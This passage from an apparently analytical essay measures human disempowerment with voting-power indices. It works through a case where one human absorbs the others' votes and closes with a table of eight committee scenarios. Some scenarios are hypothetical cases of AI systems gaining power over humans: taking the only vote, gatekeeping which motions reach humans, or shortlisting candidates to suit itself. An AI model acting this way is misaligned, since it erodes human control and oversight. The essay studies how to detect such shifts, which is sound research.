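In the eighth case, the humans keep their combined share of power, but two of the three lose all of theirs. The case starts from the earlier committee of three humans and a bloc of two AI systems, [3; 2, 1, 1, 1], in which the humans have a combined share of 1/2. One of them, Nina, takes over the other two humans' votes, and the quota rises from 3 to 4. Nina now has three votes and the bloc has two, so each needs the other to reach the quota. The humans' combined share is still 1/2, but Nina holds all of it. Her β rises from 1/4 to 1/2, while that of the other two falls from 1/4 to 0.

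The committee has also reached Moon and Boudreaux's terminal state. It used to have four minimal winning coalitions: the bloc with any one of the three humans, and the three humans without the bloc. Now it has only one, Nina with the bloc. If the quota had stayed at 3, Nina could have passed motions alone, and the humans' combined share of power would have risen from 1/2 to 1 even though two of them would have lost all of theirs.

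Whether this counts as human disempowerment depends on whose power is at stake. Nina's gain is not disenfranchisement in Bales's sense, which concerns humanity as a whole. *Human empowerment in an AI society* uses a broader definition that includes people imposing their will on others. AI could plausibly contribute to such a shift in power. A commenter on *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* points out that even if everyone had an equally intelligent AI adviser, the richest people could follow strategies that require a lot of capital, and so gain influence that almost everyone else would lose.

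The combined share is clearly the wrong measure for the two people who lost their votes. But its defender can blame the summing, because the individual shares do change, from 1/6 each to 1/2 for Nina and 0 for the others. Summing absolute values can also mislead. If Nina becomes a dictator, the sum of the three humans' β values rises from 3/4 to 1. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate avoids this by giving extra weight to the people with the least power.

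### The eight cases side by side

The shares below are Shapley–Shubik shares for all humans together, except in cases 3 and 4, where they are shares of the number of options. The other two columns give the values for each human.

| Case | Combined human share | Absolute Banzhaf | POWER | Verdict that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two independent AI systems join three humans | 1 → 3/5 | 1/2 → 3/8 | 0.583 → 0.563 | A loss by all three; only the share depends on whether the new members are human |
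| 2. The two AI systems vote as a bloc | 3/5 → 1/2 | 3/8 → 1/4 | 0.563 → 0.542 | A further loss by all three, if the analyst knows about the bloc |
| 3. An AI system gains options, the human's stay fixed | 1/2 → 1/11 | 1 → 1 | 0.909 → 0.909 | No loss of ability, unless the two compete for the same things |
| 4. Everyone loses options equally | 1/2 → 1/2 | 1 → 1 | 0.909 → 0.667 | A loss, which only POWER shows |
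| 5. An AI system takes the only vote but defers | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 0.667 → 0.667 | A loss of security, which the share and Banzhaf show |
| 6. A human with a veto approves everything | 1/2 → 1/2 | 1/2 → 1/2 | 0.583 → 0.583 | A loss if she no longer checks; POWER based on her actual behaviour falls to 0.500 |
| 7a. An AI system decides which motions reach three humans | 1 → 1/2 | 1/2 → 1/4 | 0.583 → 0.542 | A loss by all three, if the AI system counts as a player |
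| 7b. An AI system shortlists two of ten candidates to suit itself | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0.909 → 0.545 | A loss, which only POWER shows |
| 8. One human takes over the others' power | 1/2 → 1/2 | 1/4 each → 1/2, 0, 0 | 0.542 each → 0.583, 0.500, 0.500 | A loss for two of the three, which only individual values show |
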